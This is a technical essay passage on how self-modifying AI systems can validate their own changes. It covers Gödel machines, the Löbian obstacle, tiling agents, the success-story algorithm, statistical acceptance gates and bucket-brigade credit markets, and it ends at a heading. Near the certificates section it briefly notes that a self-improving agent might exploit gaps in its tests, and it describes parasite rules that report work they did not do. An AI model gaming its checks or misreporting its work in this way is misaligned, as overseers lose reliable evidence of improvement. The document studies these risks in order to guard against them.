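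Hardware can also fail, so Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic Gödel machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability. He says this may be the most realistic version.

### The cost of the search

The initial proof searcher is optimal in a technical sense. If some technique $w$ would find proofs of difficulty $k$ in $f(k)$ steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of $f(k)$. That constant is roughly $1/P(w)$, where $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$. It doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it can be enormous. Suppose techniques use ten equally likely instructions, and the technique needed is 20 instructions long. Its probability is $10^{-20}$, so even if it would find the proof in a microsecond, the search could take about three million years.

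Schmidhuber has acknowledged that large constants can make such methods impractical. His slides for a talk, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, include the line $n^3 + 10^{1000} = n^3 + O(1)$, which is correct in the notation of complexity theory, though an algorithm that needed $10^{1000}$ extra steps would take too long to be useful. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) writes that two search methods with such constants, one of them the basis of the Gödel machine's searcher, may be viewed as "academic exercises".

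The Gödel machine is supposed to escape these constants by rewriting its own searcher, but the slow initial searcher would have to find the first such rewrite. Developers could shorten that first search by supplying helpful theorems as extra axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones. The searcher could also reuse techniques that had already worked.

There is some evidence that reusing earlier solutions helps. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver is a program that searches for other programs and can copy and edit its earlier solutions. Schmidhuber first trained it on 30 simple tasks with strings of symbols. Within a few days on a personal computer, it then found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. Its experience with the earlier tasks made the search about 1,000 times faster. But the solver could check each candidate program by running it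 on the puzzle, while a Gödel machine has to prove something about the rest of its lifetime.

### Work towards an implementation

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, describes his attempt to build a Gödel machine. His design has a Solver that does useful tasks, a Searcher that looks for provably good rewrites, and a Scheduler that divides time between them. The Searcher can rewrite all three.

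One practical difficulty is that a running program changes while it inspects itself. Steunebrink built a system, Sleight, that runs a program in very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives about 50 million chances per second to pause and inspect the program. A program in Sleight can read and edit its own variables, source code and unfinished calls. It can break itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine that runs it, so the virtual machine is part of the fixed layer.

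Older designs for self-inspecting programs were based on an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Sleight imitates the tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, an arrangement Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow".

Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved for the Gödel machine, but not the problem of producing proofs. In October 2013 he was still encoding the system's rules of operation in a form that a program running on it could reason about. Automated theorem provers usually assume that the facts they reason about do not change, but here those facts included the state of the running prover. Steunebrink reported no case in which the machine had proved a rewrite useful and then made it. He also doubted that anyone could start such a program and simply wait, and he expected growing AI systems to need tests and corrections, as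 children do. The later Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes based on test results instead of proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink told MIRI that Löb's theorem might be a further hurdle, one that more computing power would not remove. The problem arises when a system must approve a successor that will make its own decisions by proof.

Suppose the assistant's memory module deletes a note only when it can prove that doing so will lose no correct answers. It finds a successor that is much better at finding such proofs. Both versions use the same formal theory, $T$. Write $D(n)$ for "deleting note $n$ loses no correct answers", and $\Box D(n)$ for "$T$ proves $D(n)$". The old module knows from the successor's code that it will delete note $n$ only if $\Box D(n)$. To conclude that the deletion is harmless, it also needs

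$$\Box D(n) \to D(n)$$

This is a small part of the claim that $T$ is sound, meaning that whatever $T$ proves is true. The old module already acts on proofs in $T$, but Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about them. By this theorem, if $T$ can describe its own proofs and proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for a statement $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. The old module can therefore prove that the successor's reasoning about note $n$ is reliable only if it can already prove that deleting note $n$ is harmless. It would have to check every note in advance, which is the work the successor was meant to do.

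*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what Löb's theorem depends on. The theory $T$ must be able to express sentences that refer to their own provability, and provability must meet three conditions. First, if $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, if an implication and its first part are provable, so is its second part. Third, $T$ can prove that anything provable is provably provable, written $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. The proof begins with a sentence $\psi$ equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", written $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.

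1. If $\psi$ is provable, then $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ is provable, and so is $\Box\psi$. It follows that $\varphi$ is provable. $T$ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
2. By assumption, $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Together these give $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
3. That is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore proves $\Box\psi$.
4. From $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

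If $\varphi$ is a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, the theorem implies that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering changes to its own source code faces the same difficulty, because it cannot establish even that its present reasoning is sound. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is unaffected, since it covers only rewrites whose target theorems the machine has proved. But the difficulty suggests that the machine may be unable to prove the target theorems for some important rewrites, namely those whose benefits depend on what the new version will later prove. A simple speed-up might avoid this problem, since the machine would rely on the same future reasoning with or without it. But if a new searcher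 would make different decisions, those decisions need to be justified.

### Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves a successor that has the same goals and makes decisions in much the same way. That successor then approves another like itself, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

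One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus the axiom that $T$ is sound, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the axiom that $T_1$ is sound, and so on. A memory module that reasons in $T_5$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_4$. After five replacements, the module reasons in plain $T$ and can't approve another in this way. Starting in $T_n$ with a larger $n$ allows more replacements, but still only $n$ of them.

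Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions that avoid this countdown. In one, the agent proves its claims for an unspecified number that stands for the levels of trust remaining. Because the number has no fixed value, parent and successor can use the same theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls the constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the constructions as a partial answer. They extended the work only crudely to uncertain environments, and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

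Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares put the problem more generally in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). If an agent could predict everything a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. It must therefore reason about the successor in general terms, for example that the successor will delete only notes it has proved redundant. The usual method of calculating expected utility doesn't do this, because it requires the agent to work out what the successor will do in each situation. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but they studied proofs because they considered them the best available formal model of reasoning in general terms.

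They also discuss a danger in making self-trust too easy. Suppose the memory module has to back up its store at some point, and each version can either do it or leave it to the next. If every version can prove that its successor will ensure the backup happens, every version can leave the job to its successor, and the backup never happens. This is called the procrastination paradox. A good solution has to allow enough trust for a version to approve its successor, but not so much that every version can put off the work.

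*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, covers both Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made progress on logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm, a logical inductor, treats its probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

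A logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is about 90% or more. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that everything it comes to believe is true.

However, the result holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also concerns trust in later beliefs produced by the same algorithm, whereas the memory module needs to evaluate a successor with a different algorithm and judge what it will do as well as what it will believe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists reasoning about oneself as a part of the physical world among the obstacles to a formal account of good reasoning.

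*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* addresses the obstacle using logics of knowledge and belief. It shows that several standard ones, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when they can express self-referring sentences, and it presents two that avoid the problem. These two describe how a reflective agent could hold beliefs without contradicting itself, but a module would still need a way to find out whether a particular successor was better.

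### A module that must approve its own successor

How much of this affects the assistant's memory module depends on what the successor will be allowed to decide. If the change only adds an index so that the module returns the same notes faster, Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the proof compares two pieces of code and doesn't have to show that future proofs will be sound. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the successor will use its own proofs to delete notes or approve further changes.

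*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests reducing the successor to a theorem-proving assistant that cannot act. The new memory module would then find proofs that notes were redundant, but an old checker would check each proof and delete the notes only if the proof was valid. The checker doesn't need to establish in advance that all the successor's proofs will be sound, because it checks each one before acting on it. This need not be slow, since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it. A system that modifies itself could use the same approach if it were forbidden from rewriting some of its own code, in this case the checker.

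Developers who wanted the successor to delete notes on its own could instead give the checker a stronger theory, $T$ plus the axiom that $T$ is sound. The checker could then prove that any successor that deletes notes only on the basis of proofs in $T$ will do no harm by deleting them. It could approve a long series of such successors without a countdown, because the checker would stay the same. But it could not prove that its own stronger theory is sound, so replacing it with another checker that used that theory would raise the original problem again. The developers would have to decide on that replacement themselves, or leave the checker in the fixed layer.

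## Can a system tell from experience that a change was an improvement?

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes anything. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber dates to 1994, lets a system make the change first and undoes it later if rewards don't come in faster. The 1997 learner described earlier, whose policy is a table of instruction probabilities, uses this algorithm to decide which changes to keep.

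### The success-story algorithm

The algorithm keeps a stack, a list whose newest entry is removed first. Before the learner changes part of its policy, it saves the old version of that part on the stack. At each checkpoint, it also adds a tag that records the time and the total reward so far. Each tag marks the start of a batch of one or more changes.

At a checkpoint, the algorithm tests the changes in this order:

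1. Compute the average reward per unit of time since the newest tag, and the average since the tag before it (or since the start of the learner's life, if there is no earlier tag).
2. If the average since the newest tag is higher, keep all the changes, add a new tag and stop.
3. Otherwise, restore the copies saved since the newest tag, delete that tag and return to step 1.

Suppose the assistant's memory module changed its learning rule at time 40, when the total reward was 10, and again at time 70, when it was 28. At time 100 the total is 40.

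| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| The change at time 40 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| The change at time 70 | 12 | 30 | 0.40 |

The average since the second change is lower than the average since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first, because 0.50 is higher than 0.40. A simpler rule that compared the assistant with its original version would have kept both, since the assistant earned only 0.25 per unit of time before the first change. But the assistant earned 0.60 between the two changes, and its average dropped just after the second.

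If the surviving tags are at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, every checkpoint leaves the learner with a history in which

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the success-story criterion. A learner that never changes itself meets it trivially.

The reward since a change includes whatever later changes earned, so the algorithm can credit an early change for making later ones possible. For example, it could keep the log of failed queries described earlier because the log helped the memory module find a better retrieval rule. But if a checkpoint came before the module found that rule, the algorithm would probably undo the log because of its small overhead.

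The learner has some control over when checkpoints happen, because one of its instructions ends a batch of changes and sets how many more rewards must arrive before the next checkpoint. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, claims that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The same instruction can also keep a bad change in place for a while. The count advances only when a reward arrives, so a change that cut off all reward would also delay the checkpoint that tests it. The 1997 learner has a partial safeguard, because no instruction's probability can fall below a small minimum, which leaves some chance of getting a reward by accident.

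### Results in mazes

In one experiment, two agents of this kind shared a 600-by-500-pixel maze, and each could see at most 50 pixels ahead. The first agent had to find a key and open a door for the second, which then had to find another key and open another door. After that, either agent could go to the goal. The agent that touched the goal received a reward of 5, and the other received 3.

Averaged over four simulations, the agents at first took about 300,000 steps to reach the goal. Within 130,000 trials, they needed only about 5,000 steps. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, couldn't solve the task. But Q-learning differs from these agents in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undoing changes.

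Another experiment from the same work does isolate the effect of the success-story algorithm. A single agent had to find four goals in a smaller maze, then five, six and seven. It searched for programs that led to each goal, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran this learner with and without the algorithm, and tuned the learning rate separately for each version. When the learner carried its experience from one set of goals to the next, it needed 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. At the end, 996 changes were still in force without the algorithm and 63 with it.

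The largest gain came when the sixth goal appeared. By then the learner assigned a high probability to the shortest program for the fifth goal. The program for the sixth differed by only one instruction, but that instruction had become unlikely. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some recent changes, which made the instruction more likely again. The first search for all six goals took 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 for the learner that kept every change.

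### A perception module that changes itself

Researchers at the University of Southampton applied the algorithm to a single module in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019). Their agent moved through mazes of 13 by 13 squares and could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring squares was free. When it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and was moved back to a starting position, with no signal that an episode had ended. On the hard mazes, it had one uninterrupted life of 80 million steps.

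A self-modifying policy chose the agent's moves and could also query a perception module or change it. In the simplest version, the module was a small neural network whose connections the policy could adjust one at a time. Each adjustment went on the stack, so the algorithm could undo it. On hard mazes with a fixed starting position, this agent eventually collected rewards at about 10% of the best possible rate, compared with 2.5% for the same policy without a perception module.

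Another version used a more powerful network with its own training method. Its final rate was about 40% with a fixed start and 50% with a random one. The same network without the self-modifying policy reached about 40% in both cases, and the two systems' average lifetime rewards did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On easy mazes, the network did better alone. However, the network alone often got stuck in side corridors, and the self-modifying policy helped with this problem. It learned to rely on the network more near the goal, where the network's output was good, and less in the corridors.

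This second version is weaker evidence for the success-story algorithm than its score suggests. The researchers kept the network's ordinary training off the stack because that training already had its own way of evaluating updates. The algorithm therefore evaluated when the agent consulted the network and which experiences it used as temporary goals, but not how the network learned. Also, the researchers counted only the agent's moves as time, not its computation, whereas in the 1997 work learning used up part of the learner's life.

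### One life gives one sample

Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm judges each change from only one example, the reward per unit of time since the change was made. No second copy of the learner runs over the same period without the change.

Luck can therefore decide whether the algorithm keeps a change. Suppose the assistant has long answered 54% of queries correctly, and a new memory rule raises its true rate to 56%. If the next checkpoint comes after 100 queries, the assistant will score 54% or lower nearly four times in ten, and the algorithm will then undo a useful change. If the rule instead lowers the true rate to 52%, the algorithm will keep it about three times in ten. With 1,000 queries before the checkpoint, each mistake happens about one time in ten.

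A harmful change that passes a checkpoint by luck is tested again at later ones, but a useful change that fails by bad luck is lost unless the learner finds it again. The Southampton agents showed a sudden peak in surviving changes just before the end of their lives. The researchers attribute this to the latest changes having been tested only a few times.

### Changing conditions and misplaced blame

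A drop in reward may have nothing to do with the system's changes. In the example above, the algorithm kept the change from time 40, after which the assistant's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.60 per unit of time. Suppose the user then takes a job with much harder travel plans, and the assistant earns only 10 more units of reward by time 200. The total is then 50, so the average is 0.25 both since the start and since time 40. The algorithm undoes the change, even if it is still the best rule available for the new job. Conversely, if the user's requests became easier, the algorithm could keep a useless change.

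Schmidhuber and colleagues say that the method makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. But undoing changes when conditions change is sometimes right, as when the sixth goal appeared in the maze. The method can also cope with some environments that get harder. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, so each agent's task got harder as the others learned. They still found sequences of changes after which their losses got smaller.

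Even if the environment stays the same, the algorithm may attribute a gain or loss to the wrong change, because it evaluates all the changes made since a tag together. If the planner and the memory module both changed at time 70, it would undo both, although only one may have caused the drop. The two agents in the maze would have had a similar problem. When one learned to open its door sooner, the other collected more reward, so the second agent's latest changes could be kept even if they hadn't helped.

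For the same reason, a system can miss the small harm from one change when other changes bring large gains. In one version of the Southampton agent, the policy could add units to the perception network. Runs that performed well usually ended with large networks, but the extra units may not have caused the good performance. On one maze, an agent with a network of only 34 units earned an average reward of 0.089 per step, while an agent with a fixed network earned 0.037. The researchers suspect that the algorithm missed small negative effects of new units because the units were added in the same batch as more useful changes.

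An old change is especially hard to remove, because the algorithm must first undo everything that came later, and it stops as soon as the newest remaining batch passes. If a slightly harmful change survived its first checkpoint and a very good one followed, the algorithm would keep both. The stack can also keep growing, because the algorithm must store a copy of every part it might need to restore.

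### Choosing repeatedly on the same test

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing every version of a module on the same tasks. But a system that makes many changes can overfit the test set, meaning that it gets better at those tasks but not at others.

This can happen even if the system never sees the answers. Suppose the memory module tries 100 new rules, none of which changes its true success rate of 54%. On a test of 1,000 queries, luck moves each score by a percentage point or two. If the rules make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 100 will score about 58%. The module adopts that rule and appears to have gained four points, but it still answers 54% of new queries correctly. A test of 10,000 queries would reduce the false gain to a little over one point, while trying more rules would increase it.

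In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) point to the same pattern in coding agents that edit a program until the visible tests pass. Ordinary machine learning also has this problem when developers use one validation set (data kept back from training to compare versions) to choose among many settings. A self-modifying system can also change which versions it is able to consider, which complicates the problem further.

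### Five kinds of change and what they make reachable

Wang and colleagues divide a learner into five parts, which they call axes, and ask how changing each part affects the range of things the learner could end up doing.

| Axis | What changes | Example in the assistant | Effect on the possible predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the learner updates itself | The memory module adjusts more slowly after each failed query | None, if the choice of predictors stays the same |
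| Representational | What the learner can express | It starts to consider the sender and subject of each note | Adds new ones |
| Architectural | How the parts connect | A second module checks the planner's conclusions | Adds new ones if the new layout can express more |
| Substrate | The machine and its memory | The assistant moves to a device with less storage | Usually none, but too little memory can prevent learning |
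| Metacognitive | Which changes it considers and accepts | It tests only changes that would save time | Mostly limits which ones it reaches |

A predictor here is any fixed way of turning inputs into answers, such as a rule for deciding whether the user will need a note again. The reachable family contains every predictor available in any version of the system that could result from changes its own rule accepts. This family is usually larger than the set of predictors the system starts with, but smaller than the set of all predictors a computer could run.

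The main theorem concerns whether a system can learn reliably from a limited amount of data. The standard definition is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". Write $R(h)$ for the true error rate of a predictor $h$. A family $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable in this sense if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any risk of failure $\delta$, some number of examples is enough for a learner to find a predictor $\hat h$ with

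$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term with "inf" is the lowest error rate that the family allows. The same number of examples has to be enough whatever the distribution of the data.

Whether this is possible depends on the family's capacity. For yes-or-no predictions, Wang and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the memory module can only choose a maximum age and keep all the notes younger than that, it can keep or discard any single note. But it can't keep the older of two notes and discard the newer, so the capacity of this family is 1.

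Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system remains learnable in this sense if and only if its reachable family has bounded capacity. If the capacity is bounded, a standard theorem gives a sufficient amount of data. Otherwise, for any amount of data there is a larger set of cases on which the family can fit every pattern of answers, so a perfect fit to the cases the system has seen would be no evidence about the others in that set.

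The bound has to apply to the whole reachable family, not just to each version separately. For example, a version that contains one fixed predictor has zero capacity, but a module that could replace itself with any of an unlimited list of such versions might be able to fit any pattern.

### How a series of useful steps can spoil learning

Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It calculates a polynomial

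$$w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_dx^d$$

and chooses the class according to whether the result is positive or negative. The learner can change the method it uses to adjust the weights $w$, which doesn't affect which functions it can express. It can also raise the degree $d$ by one whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ can cross zero at most $d$ times, and the capacity of the family is $d+1$.

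Suppose someone labels 20 numbers by tossing a coin, so there is nothing to learn. At degree 0, the learner must put every number in the same class, and it can get at least 10 right. Raising the degree never makes the best possible fit worse and often makes it better. At degree 19, the learner can match all 20 labels, whatever they are, but it still gets only about half of new labels right. With 1,000 coin tosses, it could keep improving its fit until degree 999.

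If the developers limit the degree to 3, for example, the capacity can't exceed 4 and the guarantee still holds. Without a limit, the learner can reach a family so large that no amount of data is enough. A change can therefore raise the score that the system uses to judge its changes while weakening the conditions that let it learn. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension.

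The example doesn't show that every self-modifying system will end up this way. Fit alone may not push the learner up one degree at a time, because correcting a single mistaken label in the middle of a run takes two more crossings, which require two more degrees. To prove that capacity will grow forever, Wang and colleagues assume a utility that gives a bonus for capacity itself. They also argue for a weaker claim, that other utilities can lead a system across the boundary if nothing limits its capacity.

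A system that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data, but it may still learn in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often perform far better than worst-case theory predicts, partly because real data has helpful structure.

A memory module that changes only its learning rule can't cross the boundary, because its reachable family stays the same. But it could still overfit by choosing a rule that happens to suit its past data. For training that proceeds in small steps, Wang and colleagues limit this risk by capping the sum of the step sizes. Their proof assumes that the step sizes would stay the same if one training example were replaced with another. A module that slows its learning after losing a particular note breaks this assumption, so the result doesn't cover modules whose learning rule changes in response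 to individual experiences.

Bounded capacity isn't enough to ensure that a system can learn if it damages its own memory. Wang and colleagues consider predictors that answer "yes" to every whole number at or above some threshold. This family has a capacity of only 1, but a learner with a fixed number of internal states can't learn it, because it eventually confuses sets of examples that require different thresholds.

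### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two tests, one of which is a capacity gate. Before looking at the validation data, the developers fix a family of predictors and a limit on its capacity, which depends on how much training data they have. A change passes the gate only if every predictor in the new version belongs to this family.

The validation gate requires a clear improvement on data that the system didn't train on. If $\hat R_V$ is the error rate on the validation set, the new version has to satisfy

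$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error. The developers choose $\tau$, the smallest true improvement they want to accept.

The new version's true error may be higher than its measured error by up to $\varepsilon_V$, and the old version's true error may be lower than its measured error by up to the same amount. The true improvement can therefore be smaller than the measured improvement by at most $2\varepsilon_V$. If the measured improvement is at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, the true improvement must be at least $\tau$.

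Because the margin covers the whole family at once, it also covers the luckiest of 100 useless rules. The system can therefore use the same validation set many times, and the probability that the guarantee fails doesn't increase with the number of accepted changes. But if the developers adjust the family, the limit or the margins after seeing the validation results, they need new data or a method designed for reusing a test set.

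This protection is expensive. With $\varepsilon_V$ at 3 percentage points and $\tau$ at 1, a change has to lower the measured error by 7 points. The new memory rule from earlier, which eventually raised correct answers from 540 to 595 per 1,000, would fail because it gained only 5.5 points. The margin shrinks slowly with more data. It is roughly

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

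up to a constant, where $K$ is the capacity limit, $n_V$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta_V$ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. If that constant were 1, a family with a capacity of 100 would need about 114,000 validation queries to bring the margin down to 3 points at a 5% risk.

The guarantee also requires that the examples be independent of one another and come from a distribution that doesn't change, and that the validation set be independent of the training set. Within each version, the system has to find the predictor that fits the training data best, or nearly so.

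A personal assistant would violate some of these conditions, because one travel request often leads to another and the user's requests may change as the memory improves. Wang and colleagues say that such cases need other statistical tools. A system that changes several parts at once also needs a limit on everything those changes could produce together, and nobody yet has a practical way to calculate a good one for complicated agents. The two gates also have to stay in the fixed layer, unless any change to them preserves the same limit.

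### A statistical certificate for each change

Some recent proposals use fresh data for each change. *SGM* (2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system first chooses a candidate version, and can use any earlier results to do so. It then runs the candidate and the current version on the same new tasks and records the difference in score on each one. The task distribution, the scoring rule and the accepted risk of error must be fixed before the test begins.

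Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose the old and new memory rules answer the same 1,000 fresh queries, and their results differ on 100 of them. The new rule is right on 62 and the old rule on 38. If neither rule were better, the new one would do at least this well only about 1% of the time. If each rule had answered a different set of 1,000 queries, a gain of 24 correct answers would have been weak evidence.

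A system that runs many such tests will eventually accept a useless change by luck, so each test gets a share of a total error budget. Failed tests use up their share too. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) takes over a formula from the Statistical Gödel Machine that gives test number $k$ the risk

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the total budget and $Z$ is a constant that makes all the shares add up to it. With a total of 5%, the first test can use about 3%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The new memory rule would pass as the first candidate but fail as the second. Its developers could still get a later candidate accepted by testing it for longer. For the same average gain, the tenth test needs about three and a half times as many queries as the first.

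This method keeps the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement below 5%, even if the system tests changes forever. It doesn't need a limit on capacity, because the system tests each candidate on tasks that weren't used to choose it. However, it needs a continuous supply of new tasks, and a stricter limit on false acceptances makes the system miss more real improvements.

The certificate covers only the average score over the stated distribution of tasks. If the change is a randomized training procedure, the certificate applies to the procedure's average over its runs, not to every module it produces. A certified learning rule could therefore still make a memory module work worse for a particular user.

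*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* tries to handle two further difficulties. The first is that ordinary tests become unreliable if developers check the results as they come in and stop when the answer is clear. The paper uses an anytime-valid test, which keeps its stated error rate however often they check. The second is that a change may alter the tasks the agent later receives, as when better memory leads users to ask harder questions. The method estimates the size of this shift and requires stronger evidence when the shift is large or when the current version's own score has been drifting. The statistical parts of the method come from published work, but the paper does not prove that they are safe in combination, particularly when the agent proposes its own changes and might find ways to exploit gaps in the tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical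 Guarantees* (2026) makes a related proposal.

Paired tests work best when the system can run both versions without consequences. For example, developers can have two memory rules look up the same passport number and check both answers. But they can't run both versions to find out whether a user would be happier after a year with an assistant that forgets old restaurants, because the user lives through that year only once. Developers could compare groups of users instead, if they have enough users and are willing to give some of them the worse version. For a single user's assistant, the evidence would still be one history of rewards, which luck and changing conditions can distort, as they can for the success-story algorithm.

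## How can a system credit its modules for what the whole achieves?

If the memory module evaluates a new rule by the assistant's total reward, it may undo a good rule because the planner made a bad change at the same time. If it uses recall instead, it may keep a rule that produces notes the planner can't use. The module needs its own measure of success that still depends on what the whole assistant achieves.

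Internal accounting is any scheme that divides the whole system's reward and costs among its modules. It has to include the costs because otherwise a module could search every note a hundred times for a tiny gain. Some schemes have the modules pay one another, as firms do in a market. Others compare the system's results with and without each module and calculate the shares from the difference.

### A chain of payments

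Suppose the assistant also has an executor, a module that carries out plans by booking trains and sending messages. The modules work in sequence, and each pays the previous module for the right to act on that module's output. Memory pays whichever module read the user's request.

| Module | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 | 5 from the planner | 3 |
| Planner | 5 | 8 from the executor | 3 |
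| Executor | 8 | 10 from outside | 2 |

The three profits and memory's payment of 2 add up to the 10 that came from outside, so the modules neither created nor lost money.

The memory module now tries a rule that finds better notes but costs 0.5 more to run. The planner raises its bid to 6, so the memory module's profit becomes 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5, and it keeps the rule. The price was the only information the memory module needed about the rest of the assistant.

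Whether this helps the assistant depends on why the planner bid more. If better notes lead to better bookings, the outside reward might rise to 11 and the executor's payment to 9. The planner and the executor then earn as much as before, and the three profits add up to 8.5 instead of 8. But if the outside reward stays at 10 and the planner has simply overvalued the notes, its profit drops to 2 and the sum to 7.5, so the assistant does worse even though memory has gained. A market therefore needs a way to correct or remove modules that bid badly.

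### Holland's bucket brigade

Probably the first market of this kind was John Holland's bucket brigade, which he designed for classifier systems, programs made of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition and a message. When messages on a shared list match its condition, the rule can post its own message, which may trigger other rules or an action in the world. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, gives each rule a strength, which serves both as its money and as an estimate of its usefulness. A rule with strength $s$ bids

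$$b = c\,r\,s$$

where $r$ measures how specific its condition is and $c$ is a small constant, such as 1/8. The highest bidders post their messages, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment split it equally.

Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength and receives 8 each time it wins. Its strength settles at 80, where its bid is also 8 and its profit is zero. In this scheme, a rule's strength shows its value, and the rule makes a profit or loss only while that value is changing.

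Holland also considers parasites, rules that post the right message without doing the work that should come first. In the assistant, a retrieval rule might post a message that it had found notes when it hadn't. If the planner's rule also checks for the notes themselves, it often won't act, and the parasite will have paid its bid without getting any payment in return. The parasite eventually becomes too weak to compete. But a planner that acted on the message alone would keep paying the parasite until the planner's own losses weakened it.

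A more general problem is that bids lag behind changes. The first time a sequence of rules leads to a reward, only the rules nearest the end receive credit. Holland estimates that credit takes about $n$ repetitions to reach a rule $n$ steps earlier. The same lag would occur if memory's better notes raised the outside reward to 11 and each module raised its bid only after its own income had risen.

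| Task after the change | Executor receives | Planner receives | Memory receives | Memory's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 11 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3.5 |

A test after two tasks would show that memory's profit had dropped from 3 to 2.5, and would undo a good rule. The delay also lets bad rules survive. If memory saved 0.5 by keeping sloppier notes and the outside reward fell to 9, memory would earn 3.5 for two tasks before the planner's bid dropped to 4 and memory's profit to 2.5. If memory adopted a new rule every two tasks, each loss would count against the next rule. The delay is longer in the bucket brigade itself, because a rule that bids a tenth of its strength needs about seven wins to make half the adjustment.

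Holland's remedy is a general rule, such as "going home", that stays active throughout a plan. Because it is still active when the reward arrives, it can pass more credit to the plan's first rule the next time the plan starts. The first step then gets credit after one repetition, however long the plan is. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* warns that the bucket brigade may not reinforce long sequences well enough and suggests a related remedy, a hierarchy of modules that would keep every chain short.

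### Conserved money and property rights

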